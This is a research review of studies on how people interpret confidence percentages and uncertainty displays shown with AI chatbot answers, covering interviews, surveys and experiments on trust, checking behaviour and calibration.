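Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but people gave low credibility ratings to the confident adviser who was always wrong. Those ratings were reasonable, because an adviser whose 30% forecasts are well calibrated has about a one in six chance of missing five times in a row, while one whose 95% forecasts are well calibrated has about a one in three million chance.

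A second study removed the feedback or made participants pay for it. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's performance when the adviser sounded more confident. This is the more worrying result for AI assistants, because a high percentage may discourage users from checking it and finding that it is too high.

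Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, argue that listeners trust confident speakers because those speakers put their reputation at risk. In their experiments, listeners also cared about how strong the speaker's evidence was. A confident speaker who turned out to be wrong regained trust if the evidence had been strong, as when a witness mistakes someone for an identical twin. Confident speakers who had weak evidence and were right by luck lost trust.

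Some people distrust high confidence from the start. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to allow certainty. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied, even if it was lower on average. An AI assistant that states 95% confidence in every answer could therefore look less competent than one whose figures range from 55% to 95%.

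### Do people want certainty?

The confidence heuristic implies that advisers should hide their doubts. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (2023). Ten studies were about sports results, one about deaths from COVID-19 and one about other people's preferences. Participants made a prediction, saw an adviser's prediction, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In most studies, they chose which of the two to submit.

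Half the participants saw only a best guess, for instance that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. The others saw the same guess along with a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. Two studies measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final prediction} - \text{initial prediction}}{\text{adviser's prediction} - \text{initial prediction}}$$

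Someone who starts at 35, sees a prediction of 45 and ends at 40 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In 11 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval. Not every difference was statistically significant, but if intervals had no effect, at least 11 of 12 studies would show a difference in this direction only about 0.3% of the time. The result didn't depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen isn't very credible. An interval also shows people when their own guess is far off, which may persuade them to abandon it.

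This finding is compatible with the confidence heuristic, because the experiments compared different things. Price and Stone's students chose between advisers who gave higher and lower percentages. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that included an interval with advice that stated no uncertainty. People may like an adviser to admit that the future is uncertain and still prefer one who says 90% to one who says 60%. Intervals also apply only to quantities, such as a score or a death toll, so an assistant can't give one when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia.

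The way advisers word their uncertainty also affects how people judge them. In experiments reported in *When leaders disclose uncertainty* (Løhre and Teigen, 2023), leaders who said "It is uncertain" about a decision seemed more competent than those who said "I am uncertain", by a little under half a standard deviation. In an earlier poster, *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (2020), the same researchers suggested that the confidence heuristic may apply mostly to the "I am" form.

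### What may not carry over to an AI

The exact figures from the rain survey are unlikely to apply to AI assistants. It is natural to misread a chance of rain as a share of the hours or the region, but neither reading fits an answer about a drug dose. The general tendency to fill in a missing reference class probably does carry over, and could be stronger with assistants because users get less feedback. A forecaster predicts the same kind of event every day, and the public soon sees whether it rained. An assistant answers questions about medicine, tax and film history, and most users never find out how often it was right in each.

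The effects of wording are also uncertain for AI assistants. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* includes a study of how *New York Times* articles express uncertainty, but that study excluded statements by machines and algorithms. Users might read an assistant's "I" as a sign of personal judgment or as standard software phrasing. If they read it as judgment, the studies of professors and novices suggest that its effect depends on whether they consider the assistant an expert. A user could then find "I am 90% sure" reassuring in an answer about grammar but off-putting in one about their own health.

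Sah and colleagues distinguish two explanations for the confidence heuristic. People may use it as a quick shortcut, or they may have reasoned that confident people are usually right. Without feedback, people trust the confident adviser in either case, so experiments with human advisers often can't tell the two apart. Responses to an AI could differ depending on the explanation. If people trust confidence because the speaker has a reputation to lose, users who realize that the assistant has none should discount its percentages, whereas users who respond automatically will still trust a high figure.

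The penalty for overconfidence may also be weaker. Participants in the weight-guessing study saw one adviser make five mistakes in a row on a single task. But someone who catches an assistant getting a film's release date wrong may not treat the error as evidence about its medical answers, and may be right not to.

Gaertig and Simmons's result is the most likely to apply to AI assistants, since the advice came from a statistical model in ten of their 12 studies. But each model did only one task, and most of them predicted sports, where people expect surprises. Many questions put to an assistant have answers that can be looked up. People may see a wide range from a football model as honest, but if an assistant says it is "75% sure" of a dose listed in drug references, they may just think it doesn't know the dose.

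## What users say a confidence figure means

Studies of weather forecasts and financial advisers can only suggest how people might read a percentage from a chatbot. A more direct method is to show people one and ask what they think it means. Warren and colleagues did this in March 2025, before their survey and labetalol experiment. They held one-hour online interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools daily or weekly.

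The participants looked at mock-ups of a phone conversation with a chatbot about a medicine's side effects. The chatbot's first reply had a high confidence rating and its second had a low one. In one version these ratings were 85% and 30%. Other versions used the labels "high" and "low", a symbol that opened an explanation, or phrases such as "reliable sources agree". The interviewers asked participants what they thought the ratings were based on and how they would react if a rating was wrong.

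### Five readings from eight people

Some participants took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate.

A few users linked the figure to the source that the chatbot cited. A 17-year-old said it gave the idea that the reply was "100% accurate to what the source said". On this reading, the figure concerns only how faithfully the reply repeats one source, so a chatbot that correctly copied a 500 mg starting dose from a mistaken web page would deserve 100%. Warren and colleagues mention in their discussion that some people also took the figure to mean agreement among sources, but they quote nobody saying so.

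One participant, a 23-year-old woman, interpreted confidence as a sign of effort. She said that if a chatbot told her it was very confident, she would think, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

The mock-ups may have encouraged interviewees to interpret the confidence figure as being about sources. One used the phrase "reliable sources agree", and another had a pop-up explaining that the rating depended on the quality of the sources. The interviews show that people can interpret a confidence figure this way, but people who see only "85%" might not think of sources.

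According to the paper, no participant took the figure as the chatbot's past record. The paper also did not report a clear case of the conviction reading. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants. If one user in five held the track-record reading, a sample of eight would still include none of them about 17% of the time.

Several participants switched between readings during the same interview. Warren and colleagues conclude that these people had several conflicting ideas of what confidence is. They may instead have had no settled idea and worked one out each time the interviewer asked. The interviews also moved from percentages to explanations and then to source links, so people may have adjusted their answers to whatever was on the screen. In any of these cases, what someone says about the figure at one moment does not reliably predict how they will read it later.

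Most participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage was vague if nobody explained how the system had calculated it. Participants did disagree about what the number measured, which supports this objection. The researchers also labelled the same percentages "confidence", "reliability" or "certainty", but they don't report whether the label changed how people interpreted them.

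### Why the reading matters

Warren and colleagues argue that each reading implies a different guarantee. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean "already verified" is likely to check less than someone who takes it to mean "85% likely correct", even if the chatbot has not checked anything.

The 23-year-old's remark fits this argument, but she was only saying what she would do, and the researchers didn't watch anyone check an answer. There is also some reason to doubt that people act on the interpretations they describe. The 17-year-old who linked the figure to the cited source also said that confidence could help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". That makes sense if the figure indicates how likely a mistake is. If it only measures how well the reply matches its source, a high figure gives him no reason to skip checking whether the source is right.

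People's reactions to mistakes suggest that they may also treat a high figure as a promise that the answer is right. Participants thought a correct answer with low confidence would be confusing but acceptable, while a wrong answer with high confidence would be serious. The same 17-year-old said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. Yet if 85% is the chance of being right, about one in seven answers with that figure should be wrong.

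Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI users holds each reading. The interviews can't be used to estimate it, because they had only eight participants, none over 29. Even if those eight had been a random sample, a reading held by one of them would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about 53%.

A survey could fill this gap fairly easily. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) used a suitable method for a different kind of percentage. Participants rated how well they understood a figure labelled "Your Estimated Risk" and then explained it in their own words, and the researchers scored the explanations. The survey could ask about "90% confident" in the same way, without giving people a list of interpretations to choose from. Asking them more than once would help, since people can switch interpretations.

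### Wanting to know and asking

In their May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot is not confident in its response. The answers depended on the subject:

| Subject | Share who thought it important |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday needs, such as recipes | 59% |
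| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

The question didn't define "not confident". Two people could both call a warning important, one because they wanted the odds of a mistake and the other because they wanted to know whether the chatbot had looked anything up. The percentages show that people want some kind of warning, especially when a mistake could be serious, but they don't show what the warning should include.

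Few people seek that warning themselves. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common checks in the survey, along with comparing several chatbots. People may not realize they can ask. They may also doubt a chatbot's rating of its own answer and prefer independent evidence from a web search. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The survey also relies on people's own accounts of how often they check. Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. People may overstate how often they check. In the interviews, the 23-year-old who trusted that a confident chatbot had double-checked said she probably wouldn't inspect its sources if she were in a rush.

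Chat logs give a partial view of what people do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user either asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Both responses were generally more common after answers that expressed uncertainty, which were slightly more likely to prompt requests than disputes.

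This fits with the interviewees who saw low confidence as a cue to check. But Biswas and Lin searched for hedging language, not percentages. Difficult questions may also make the chatbot hedge more and the user check more, even if the hedging has no effect. And the logs don't record when someone leaves the chat to look up the answer, which is one of the most common forms of checking in the survey.

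### Professionals want to know where the number comes from

Some professional fact-checkers also struggle to interpret confidence figures. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work*, including some who use tools that estimate whether an image or video was made by AI. A tool might report that a file is likely to contain AI-generated content, with a score of "99.9%". Four of the ten didn't understand how tools calculated such scores or how to interpret them. One, a journalist and director in Poland, asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?"

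Another Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70% would make him trust the answer less. He wanted the tool to give the reason for the uncertainty, such as a report it had used coming from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. That would tell him what to check next. Still, fact-checkers do use the scores. One in India had been only 50% sure that something was AI-generated, and felt surer when a tool reported high confidence that it was.

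Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not change how confident people are in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested this with roughly 200 participants, who rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 when the AI's uncertainty was explained, 5.70 when its verdict was explained, and 5.78 with no explanation. The AI's certainty had a small effect, with averages of about 5.9 when it was high and 5.6 when it was low. These ratings don't show whether the explanations helped people understand the uncertainty, which is what the fact-checkers had asked for.

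Explanations of how to read a display can also fail. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of staff absences and patients' care needs on 16 nurses and shift planners. The charts showed 95% prediction intervals, bands meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. A wide band means that the forecast is uncertain. But when asked to find the most uncertain day, participants often looked for the highest band instead of the widest. They confused the amount of work predicted with the uncertainty of the prediction, much as some people in the rain survey thought that the percentage described the amount of rain. A note explaining the chart didn't solve the problem.

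Participants could understand the uncertainty bands and still not know how to act on them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning some spare staff for days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. On average, participants felt less confident in their decisions when the chart showed uncertainty.

That isn't necessarily a bad result, since a planner should feel less sure about a decision that depends on an uncertain forecast. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied 17 non-experts who used a system that predicted house prices. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, seeing the uncertainty led these people to think more carefully and rely less on the system. But both studies used predictions of quantities, so they provide little evidence about how people read "90% confident" beside a factual answer.

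Physicians come closest to asking for a track record. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found that they wanted to judge AI systems by measures such as accuracy, error rates and false positives, which are calculated from results over many patients. This may reflect their training, since doctors judge other diagnostic tests this way. They also worried that "the software will never say that it doesn't know," as one radiologist put it, and that it gives an answer even when a doctor would remain unsure.

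A system's good record may not apply to a particular patient. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) notes that a patient may have additional illnesses that were absent from the training data. This is the reference class problem again, and a doctor cannot detect it from the confidence figure. The paper recommends that clinicians know what data the developers used, and that someone investigate cases in which a system is confident but wrong.

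### What design guides tell developers

In its design guidance, Apple advises developers to know what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, and not to show the values if they aren't sure how they relate to the quality of the results. Even a meaningful value may not help the user. Apple gives the example of a music app, where labeling a new song "97% match" is less useful than "Because you listen to pop music". For a travel app that predicts prices, Apple suggests advice such as "This is a good time to buy".

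Apple makes an exception for subjects where people expect numbers, including weather forecasts. The rain survey suggests some caution about this exception, since people can be familiar with a number without knowing what it refers to.

*Explainability + Trust*, by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), is more wary of numbers, calling numeric confidence "risky" because it assumes that users understand probability. It asks what a user should do differently when a system is 87% certain rather than 85.8%, which is close to the Polish journalist's question. It advises developers who show a percentage to give users enough context to understand it.

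Two of PAIR's examples show how easily a confidence figure can lose its context. In one, a plant app identifies a photo as "Poison oak (80%)". In another, an app "categorizes images with 80% confidence on average". The first figure applies to one photo and the second is an average across many, but a user could easily mistake either for the other. An app could also average 80% confidence and be right only half the time, so the second figure doesn't measure accuracy.

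Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a score represents, such as the likelihood that the answer is correct or its faithfulness to a source. They also like the 17-year-old's suggestion that the chatbot highlight the less certain parts of a reply, which would show users where to start checking. The nurses' trouble with their charts suggests that developers should test any explanation before relying on it.

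Google PAIR also recommends testing, and suggests asking users how much they trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust, and whether they are satisfied with the explanation. None of these questions is about what people think the percentage means. A developer could get good answers to all of them from users who wrongly believe that "80%" means the app has checked its answer.

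## Experiments that show users a percentage with the answer

An experiment can show how much a confidence figure changes people's opinion of an answer by putting different figures under the same answer and choosing at random who sees which. What people say about the figures doesn't show this. Warren and colleagues ran such an experiment in June 2025, after their interviews and survey, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly.

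### One screenshot, six designs

Each participant saw a single screenshot in which a user asks how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take. Some replies were right and some were wrong. The wrong ones said to water the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 m/s² instead of 2, or started the drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The researchers used six designs:

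| Design | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage under the reply | 85% | 30% |
| Label under the reply | high | low |
| Label in its own chat bubble | high | low |
| Source icons with matching wording | experts agree | few sources say this |
| Source icons alone | – | – |
| No indicator | – | – |

The confidence level had nothing to do with whether the reply was right, so people who ignored it lost nothing.

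Participants viewed the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the reply's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). The average rating was 3.62 when the stated confidence was low and 3.77 when it was high, a difference of 0.15 points. Someone who took the percentages literally might choose "mostly inaccurate" (2) at 30% and "mostly accurate" (4) at 85%, a difference of two points.

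These averages combine all four designs that showed a confidence level. The gap between high and low confidence did not differ significantly between designs, but only about 1,000 people saw a percentage, so the analysis could easily miss a difference of a tenth of a point between percentages and the other designs.

Participants were also poor at judging the replies themselves. They rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, a difference about as large as the effect of the randomly assigned confidence level.

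Initial trust was lowest for percentages. It was significantly higher for labels under the reply (by 0.13 standard deviations) and for source icons alone (by 0.16). No design differed significantly from showing no indicator. One possible reason for the low trust is that 85% makes the 15% chance of error explicit, while "high" does not. Another is that 30% sounds worse than "low". The comparison combines high and low confidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

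Participants trusted the medical replies least. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, but the effect of confidence level on perceived accuracy didn't vary significantly by topic.

### After people learn the right answer

On the next screen, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right and rated it again. The differences in trust between the six designs disappeared, but trust now differed by almost two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

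Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues think people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation that the indicator created. This is plausible, but people who saw high confidence probably also trusted the chatbot more to begin with. If everyone ended up at the same low level of trust after a wrong answer, trust would fall further among those who started higher, even if they judged the error no more harshly. The effect of confidence depended slightly on whether the answer was right (p = 0.025), which a higher starting point alone would not explain. People may have judged confident errors more harshly, or high confidence may have kept some of its benefit when the answer was right.

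The researchers suggest that developers may do better with conservative confidence indicators. This might protect trust, but a figure below the assistant's real accuracy is also miscalibrated and would lead users to check answers that are right.

### Why 85% and 30% made so little difference

Some people may have paid no attention to the figure. If so, many would not recall it afterwards, and a more prominent display would have a larger effect. Putting the label in its own chat bubble did not significantly widen the gap between high and low confidence, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Others may have noticed the figure but doubted that a chatbot can rate its own answers. They would remember it, and might start using it if they saw evidence that it was usually accurate.

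Conflicting readings of the percentage could also hide a larger effect. Someone who sees 30% and admires the chatbot's honesty might rate the reply higher, while someone who takes 30% as the chance that the answer is right would rate it lower. If so, ratings would vary widely, and grouping people by how they read the figure would reveal opposite effects.

The ratings varied too little for low confidence to have had large opposite effects on different participants. If it had moved half of them up by a full point and the other half down by a full point, that alone would have produced a standard deviation of 1.0. The actual standard deviation was 0.92, which includes every other source of disagreement. 85% is also better than 30% under most interpretations, whether the number is a chance, a track record or a sign of effort. More likely, differing interpretations weakened the effect without reversing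 it, because some participants saw the percentage as a reason to change their rating and others didn't. If so, telling everyone what the percentage means should make the effect larger.

The design may have kept the effect small. No participant saw both 85% and 30%, so none could compare the two figures. Participants also had no decision to make and nothing to lose by being wrong. If this explanation is right, the effect should be larger when people see many figures and earn money for good judgments.

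### A percentage with money at stake

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, ran an experiment with both of these features. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no questions, which the researchers built by combining facts from Wikidata, an online database. After each answer, participants gave the probability that they were right. They could then revise the answer and the probability.

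Before revising, one group saw nothing new and another saw the answer of a language model (GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all now old). A third saw the answer and a line stating that the model "indicated that its answer is correct with probability", followed by a percentage. This wording makes clear that the percentage applies to that one answer, so participants had less to guess about its meaning than someone who sees a bare "85%".

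The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. For one randomly chosen question, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100%. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, the participant won the bonus only if the answer was right. Otherwise, the participant's chance of winning the bonus was the number drawn. Suppose someone is 70% sure but claims 90%, and the computer draws 80%. That person has a 70% chance of the bonus, but would have had an 80% chance with an honest report.

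Of the 1,364 people who finished, the analysis uses 1,161. It appears to leave out those who often reported less than 50% confidence, which makes little sense on a yes-or-no question because the other answer would then be the better choice. The results for the rest were:

| Group | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
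| No model answer | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| Answer and percentage | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 14.6 points |

Seeing the model's answer helped people get more questions right. Adding the percentage did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it made them significantly more overconfident.

The percentages were far too high. On the 2,000 questions used in the experiment, the three models stated an average confidence of about 92% but were right about 70% of the time. People who saw the figures were right about as often as the models, and their confidence fell between the models' stated confidence and accuracy, so they discounted the figures, but not by enough. The experiment shows the effect of inflated percentages; a well-calibrated 70% would have given people much less reason to feel sure.

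The change came almost entirely from people whose initial confidence in an answer was below the median. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the percentage, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1.

Lower percentages didn't work as warnings. When a model stated 90% or less, its answer didn't improve participants' accuracy, but their overconfidence rose by 13 points when the percentage was hidden and by 16 points when it was shown. Most of these lower figures were between 80% and 90%, a range that includes the 85% Warren and colleagues used as their high figure. For these models, 85% was a sign that the answer was less reliable, and each ten-point drop in GPT-4o's stated confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in its accuracy. But participants were only about 68% sure of their own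 answers, and they had no way of knowing that 85% was low for the model.

People who saw percentages also gave their own first answers faster than the other two groups, a difference that was absent in the first round and appeared over the later ones. They may have put less effort into a guess they expected to revise.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding the percentage raised confidence by about five points more than the answer alone did, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. In the screenshot experiment, high confidence raised accuracy ratings by about 0.16 standard deviations compared with low confidence. The difference fits the idea that people respond more to a figure when they have something at stake, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues compared a percentage with no percentage, asked for a probability, explained what the figure meant, and had people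 answer first. Any of these could account for the larger effect.

The two experiments also measured different kinds of confidence, because people judged the chatbot's reply in the screenshot experiment and their own final answer in this one. The two are the same when someone adopts the model's answer, but a person who rejects it and is 80% confident in their own answer is only 20% confident in the model's.

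### Uncertainty for words, steps and whole answers

One percentage for a whole reply doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed figures help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, each with a reply from GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could open source links or search the web before answering.

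Every group except the comparison group could see uncertainty figures, so a higher number meant less confidence. The whole-answer group saw a red bar and a line such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%". Another group saw a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. A third group saw the doubtful words shaded red and could hover over a word to see its exact value.

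| What people saw | Accepted the AI's answer | Gave the right answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One figure for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Figures for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Figures for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. Shading the words made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. One explanation is that a fluent reply consists mostly of predictable words, so most of it looks reliable even if its conclusion is false.

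People who saw the diagram clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when there was no uncertainty display, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. If so, they made the same mistake as the interviewee who thought a confident chatbot had already double-checked. But the diagram also reorganized the reply into arguments, and this extra explanation may have discouraged checking more than the numbers did.

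The whole-answer figure is the closest of the three to a statement like "90% confident". People who saw it felt less sure of their own answers but were no better at spotting mistakes. They accepted about 77% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% in the group without figures. These differences aren't significant, and with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

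The whole-answer group reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%), as a good confidence figure should encourage people to do. However, people who saw no figure also searched somewhat more often when the AI was wrong, so the figure may not have caused the difference. The experiment measured about ten outcomes for each display, so a few significant results would be likely by chance. The drop in link clicking is more convincing than most of the results because it is large and people also reported relying more on the AI.

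Some participants did use the numbers as a cue. One said that at around 50% uncertainty, "I had to really dig to try and fact check the response". Others complained that they didn't understand how the system had calculated the numbers, or that the numbers didn't match the quality of the answers. The researchers had left them uncalibrated to reflect what current systems might show.

Calling the number "uncertainty" could also cause mistakes. The 87% appeared under a wrong answer about when US regulators approved a drug, so it was an appropriate warning, but a hurried reader used to confidence figures might take it as reassurance. The experiment included no question about what people thought the number meant, so it can't show how often this happened.

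### Probabilities from an AI and from an expert

People may also value the same number differently depending on who gives it. Nakamura and Kimura (2026), in *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, asked 222 university students to evaluate 23 phrases about the chance that a stock would rise. Some phrases used numbers and others used words, and the source was either an AI or a human expert.

Students found extreme probabilities more informative than moderate ones, whichever of the two sources gave them. Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen had similarly found that people prefer a forecast of 10% or 90% to one of 50%, perhaps because an extreme figure is closer to a definite prediction. Nakamura describes their research in *How surprising is “1% for winning 1000yen”*.

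Nakamura and Kimura's explanation is that a probability is informative when it differs from what the listener already believed. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula is

$$D = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ is what the listener believed beforehand. The result, in bits, is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Someone with no idea whether a stock will rise ($q$ = 50%) gets 0.53 bits from a forecast of 90%, 0.12 bits from 30% and nothing from 50%.

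The best-fitting model gave this difference less weight when the forecast came from an AI. It also implied that students who heard the AI's forecast had thought a rise less likely beforehand. Nakamura and Kimura interpret this as a more cautious attitude towards AI. However, they inferred the students' prior beliefs from the ratings, and a model with different assumptions might divide the effect between belief and weight differently.

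The formula also suggests that high and low figures should affect users unequally. A user who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time gets only about 0.01 bits from "85% confident", but 0.84 bits from "30% confident". The high figure is close to what this user already thought, so almost all of the effect should come from the low one, although even an informative figure may not persuade someone who doesn't believe it. Comparing people who see 85%, 30% or no figure would test this. The stock forecasts can't test it, because they are predictions about the future and the students only evaluated the phrases.

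### Numbers, labels and first-person wording

Most of the young people in the interviews preferred percentages to labels, but labels led to slightly more trust in the screenshot experiment. People can like the precision of a number and still find "high confidence" more reassuring than 85%. More trust is not necessarily better, since half the replies were wrong.

The choice between numbers and words may matter no more than how the interface displays them. People's overall impression of the chatbot was 0.13 standard deviations better when a label appeared under the reply than when the same label appeared in a chat bubble. That difference is about as large as the difference in trust between labels and percentages.

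It is also hard to find a word that matches a given number. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people put numbers on phrases expressing uncertainty. The researchers used statements that nobody could verify, so that participants would judge how likely the speaker thought each statement was without relying on their own beliefs. A developer could use the resulting numbers to choose a label that sounds like 85%, but users who agree on how sure the assistant sounds may still disagree about whether it is right.

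First-person wording had a clearer effect in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment from when chatbots were newer to most people. In it, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI that sometimes expressed uncertainty in words. They relied less on wrong answers and were right more often when the AI expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. First-person doubt also made leaders seem less competent.

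That experiment compared different wordings with each other and with no expression of uncertainty, so its result doesn't show that words work better than numbers. It also tested only expressions of doubt. "I'm 90% sure" combines the first person with a high number, and none of these experiments compares it with "90%" alone.

Users have also had more time to learn that chatbots make mistakes. In the 2025 survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents had noticed at least one inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. In the 2026 medical experiment, many of the participants who saw no uncertainty figures checked answers anyway, and some said they did so because AI had given them wrong answers before. "I'm not sure" may now affect such users less than it did in 2024, because they already expect mistakes.

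## Experiments that separate the track record from the single answer

Some researchers have varied a system's overall accuracy separately from its confidence in one answer, because an experiment that shows people a single percentage can't reveal which of the two they take it to mean. They mostly used systems that make one kind of prediction, such as whether someone will want a second date, instead of chatbots.

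### Stated accuracy

For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had 1,994 people predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about a person and their date, guessed whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guess. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told others that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. The stated accuracies were all true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies that agreed on all 40 dates.

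A higher stated accuracy made people trust the model more and switch to its prediction more often, but the effect was small. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarize the rates in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Without a stated accuracy, people's final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time, and people who first disagreed with it switched 30% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither rate. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

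Someone who took 95% at face value would have followed the model almost every time. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no significant difference, so a lack of motivation may not be why participants didn't. They may have doubted that the record applied to the dates in front of them, or thought they were good at judging dates themselves. Halfway through, the researchers told participants how often they and the model had been right so far, and people tended to trust the model more if it had been right more often than they had. This fits the last explanation, since a track record is a reason to follow the model only if it is better than one's own.

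The feedback also weakened the effect of the stated accuracy, and nearly removed it when the model had been right only 55% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026) found, over 50 rounds with 200 participants, that people can also learn from experience to correct misleading confidence figures. But people may give less weight to an AI's record than to a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results. A better record raised expectations most when the researchers attributed it to a human forecaster.

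### Explaining what 75% accurate means

People might respond weakly to an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. To test this, He and colleagues explained the figure with analogies. They had 281 people decide whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

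Stating the system's accuracy, with or without an analogy, didn't significantly change how often people followed its advice. Participants' final decisions were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% with the percentage, and 48% with the percentage and an analogy. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so participants would have scored 70% by always following it. He et al. suspect that people overrated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got 43% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

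The lower accuracy with analogies is harder to explain, but the researchers think the comparisons made people more aware that the system could fail. One participant wrote, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time", and someone who believes that will take "as reliable as the weather forecast" to mean much less than 75%. Of the 57 people who commented negatively on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself. In a follow-up with 248 people, participants relied on the system to a similar degree with each of the three analogies, although they knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains. Every application in the follow-up came with an analogy, so it couldn't test whether analogies reduced accuracy again.

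These analogies convey how large 75% is, but not which loans the system had been tested on. Participants couldn't have used the overall accuracy to decide which advice to reject, even if they had understood it perfectly, because it was the same for every application. About half of their mistakes were rejecting the system's correct advice, and the rest were accepting its wrong advice. Trusting the system more would have reduced the first kind of mistake but increased the second.

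Stating accuracy as an error rate, such as "wrong one time in four" instead of "75% accurate", may have a stronger effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute) compared the two framings in a medical task and found that emphasizing the risk of error did more than emphasizing accuracy to keep people from adopting the AI's biases.

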